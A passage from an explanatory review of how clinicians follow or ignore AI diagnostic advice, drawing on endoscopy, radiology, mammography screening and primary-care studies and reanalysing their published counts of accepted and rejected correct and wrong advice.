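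In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians real children's records with an AI's suggested diagnosis. They selected some cases because the AI had got them wrong. On those cases, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time. This fits the idea that expertise protects clinicians against wrong AI advice, but the percentages imply only ten decisions, four by trainees and six by fully trained clinicians.

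### Endoscopists who ignored good advice

A larger study of natural errors looked at Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. Doctors inspect the lining with a camera, and an AI can lay a heatmap over suspicious areas of the video. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial in which 22 endoscopists assessed 96 videos with and without such an AI.

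The published counts cover 1,034 assessments, each made once without the AI and once with it. The AI was right in 880 of them.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopist right without AI | 72.7% | 45.5% |
| Endoscopist right with AI | 81.3% | 35.7% |
| Change | +8.5 points | −9.7 points |

In 165 of the 1,034 assessments (16%), endoscopists ended with a wrong diagnosis even though the AI was right. In 154 of these, they started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it. In the other 11, they gave up a right diagnosis that the AI supported. According to the paper's abstract, endoscopists changed 9% of their initially correct diagnoses to wrong ones, but based on the counts, 9% is these 11 cases' share of all changed diagnoses.

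*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) warns that such under-reliance can lead to deaths. In this trial, it was much more common than being misled. Endoscopists left 154 of their own mistakes uncorrected when the AI was right, and gave up only 20 right answers because the AI was wrong. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have been right in 85% of cases instead of 74%. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong makes under-reliance look less important than it would be with an accurate tool.

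The endoscopists were not much better than Küper's dermatologists at choosing when to follow the AI. They switched 36% of the time (86 of 240) when the AI contradicted a wrong diagnosis and 29% of the time (20 of 70) when it contradicted a right one, a difference that chance could explain. If doctors can't tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice, they will ignore much of the good and accept some of the bad. Encouraging them to trust the AI more would lead them to accept more of its bad advice as well as more of its good advice.

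Roser and colleagues attribute the ignored advice partly to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust algorithms. In interviews, endoscopists often couldn't give a specific reason for overruling the AI, except that it "did not feel right". The four experts adopted 28% of the corrections the AI offered them and the others adopted 38%, but the two groups resisted its errors about equally often (72% and 71%). With only four experts, these comparisons are very uncertain.

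The trial also shows why planted errors can do more measured harm than natural ones. Without the AI, endoscopists were right only 45.5% of the time on the videos it got wrong, so they had fewer right answers to give up. Giving up right answers lowered their accuracy on those videos by 13 percentage points, before counting the five mistakes they corrected. If the AI's errors had fallen on videos as easy as the rest, giving up the same share of right answers would have lowered their accuracy by 21 points.

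Natural errors may also come with a warning sign, such as an unsteady heatmap. The heatmap was steady in 82% of cases where endoscopists corrected a mistake, but in only 38% of cases where they changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Planted errors shown with a steady box or a high confidence score lack this warning.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They recruited the radiologists mostly through companies that read images remotely for US healthcare providers. The team compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

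The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but did not become significantly more accurate on average. The radiologists did better when the AI predicted with confidence that an abnormality was absent, and when they were unsure. They did worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and when they had been confident that there was no abnormality.

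Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two separate mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence even though it came from the same X-ray they had just read. The team's model describes both mistakes in terms of log odds, where the odds of a probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). Leaving out a constant, the best-fitting version is

log odds with AI = 0.87 × own log odds + 0.26 × AI evidence.

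The AI evidence is the log odds of the AI's prediction minus the log odds of the abnormality's prevalence. An ideal reader would give both terms a weight of 1 but count only what the AI adds to what the reader already knows.

Suppose that 20% of patients have an abnormality. For one patient, a radiologist puts the probability at 30% and the AI puts it at 5%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist lowers the estimate to 24%. Giving the AI's evidence full weight would lower it to 9%, so the radiologist disregards most of the information in a useful prediction.

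For another patient, the radiologist estimates 60% and the AI 40%. Since both looked at the same shadow, the AI's lower figure is probably a reason for the radiologist to be less sure. But 40% is twice the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as new evidence raises the estimate to 65%. The radiologist has given the AI too little weight and has still been misled by it. Giving the AI full weight while still treating its figure as new evidence would make the error worse, raising the estimate to 79%.

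AI errors can therefore still mislead clinicians who use AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's assessment with their own properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

### Stakes, information and interruptions

Participants in an experiment may be careless because no patient can come to harm. Agarwal's results are somewhat reassuring, because the radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally read the same X-rays for patient care. Offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the effects of the AI. But $120 is a much weaker incentive than the fear of harming a patient or being sued.

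It isn't clear whether fear of liability would make clinicians follow AI advice more or less often. Sánchez points out that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a right one. He cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

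Many participants also had less information than they would have at work. Groh's dermatologists saw only photographs, and included the right condition among their first three guesses 38% of the time. With so little information, people might rely on the AI more than they would with a patient in the room. Agarwal's experiment tested this by adding the clinical history. The history brought radiologists' answers 4% closer to the specialists', but had no significant effect on how much the AI changed their answers. At least for chest X-rays, missing information doesn't seem to have increased reliance on the AI.

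Other conditions probably make experiments understate the problem. Participants can usually work without interruption and know that researchers will examine their answers. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that automation bias becomes more likely with a heavy workload, a complex task or little time. A doctor in a crowded emergency department at night faces all three.

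### The models in the experiments

In many planted-error experiments, the researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using a working model. Agarwal's radiologists used CheXpert, a chest X-ray model from 2019. The chatbot experiments used models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-4 Scout. The most recent model was ChatGPT-5.1, in the traffic-light trial by Qazi's group, so these results do not cover the systems of late 2026.

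The planted-error results remain relevant when a newer model comes out, because the researchers chose the advice. But a newer model changes how often clinicians see errors in practice, and probably what kinds of errors they see. If a better model fails mainly on the hardest cases and gives fluent explanations, clinicians may find its rare mistakes harder to catch than those in the experiments.

### Evidence from routine care

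Field studies could settle some of these questions, but few measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025. Most measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

The Swedish MASAI trial, the strongest trial in routine care that Sánchez reviews, is reassuring about the overall effect of AI support. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), which suggests that the AI did not cause many missed cancers. But these results average over right and wrong advice. Readers could still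 have missed some cancers because the AI had not marked them, as Taib's readers did, if its help led them to find more cancers than they missed this way.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that comments on clinicians' decisions during real visits and rates the level of concern as red, yellow or green. Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits where the final rating for diagnosis was red and in 20.5% of those where it was green. So clinicians who left a red warning unresolved were often right, in the reviewers' judgment. Some diagnoses rated green were wrong, but the figures don't show whether the rating led anyone to overlook an error. The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (0.23 for diagnosis, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Over time, clinicians made fewer of the mistakes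 that trigger a red warning, even before the tool commented, so they may have learned from it.

The closest measurement of clinicians accepting wrong computer advice comes from older ECG software. *Black Box Warning*, an article about LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that the computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart rhythm or prevent clots. The acceptance rate is close to the 29% of right answers that Roser's endoscopists gave up, although some of these clinicians might have misread the ECG without the computer, as Tsai's residents often did.

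Other figures look lower because they include only the cases in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for wrong advice from a computer, as a share of all cases. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians did this in 6% of cases. The equivalent figure for Roser's endoscopists is 2%, because the AI was usually right and, when it was wrong, their own judgment was often wrong too. A hospital that calculated the rate this way could report a very low figure even if its doctors accepted a large share of the wrong advice they received.
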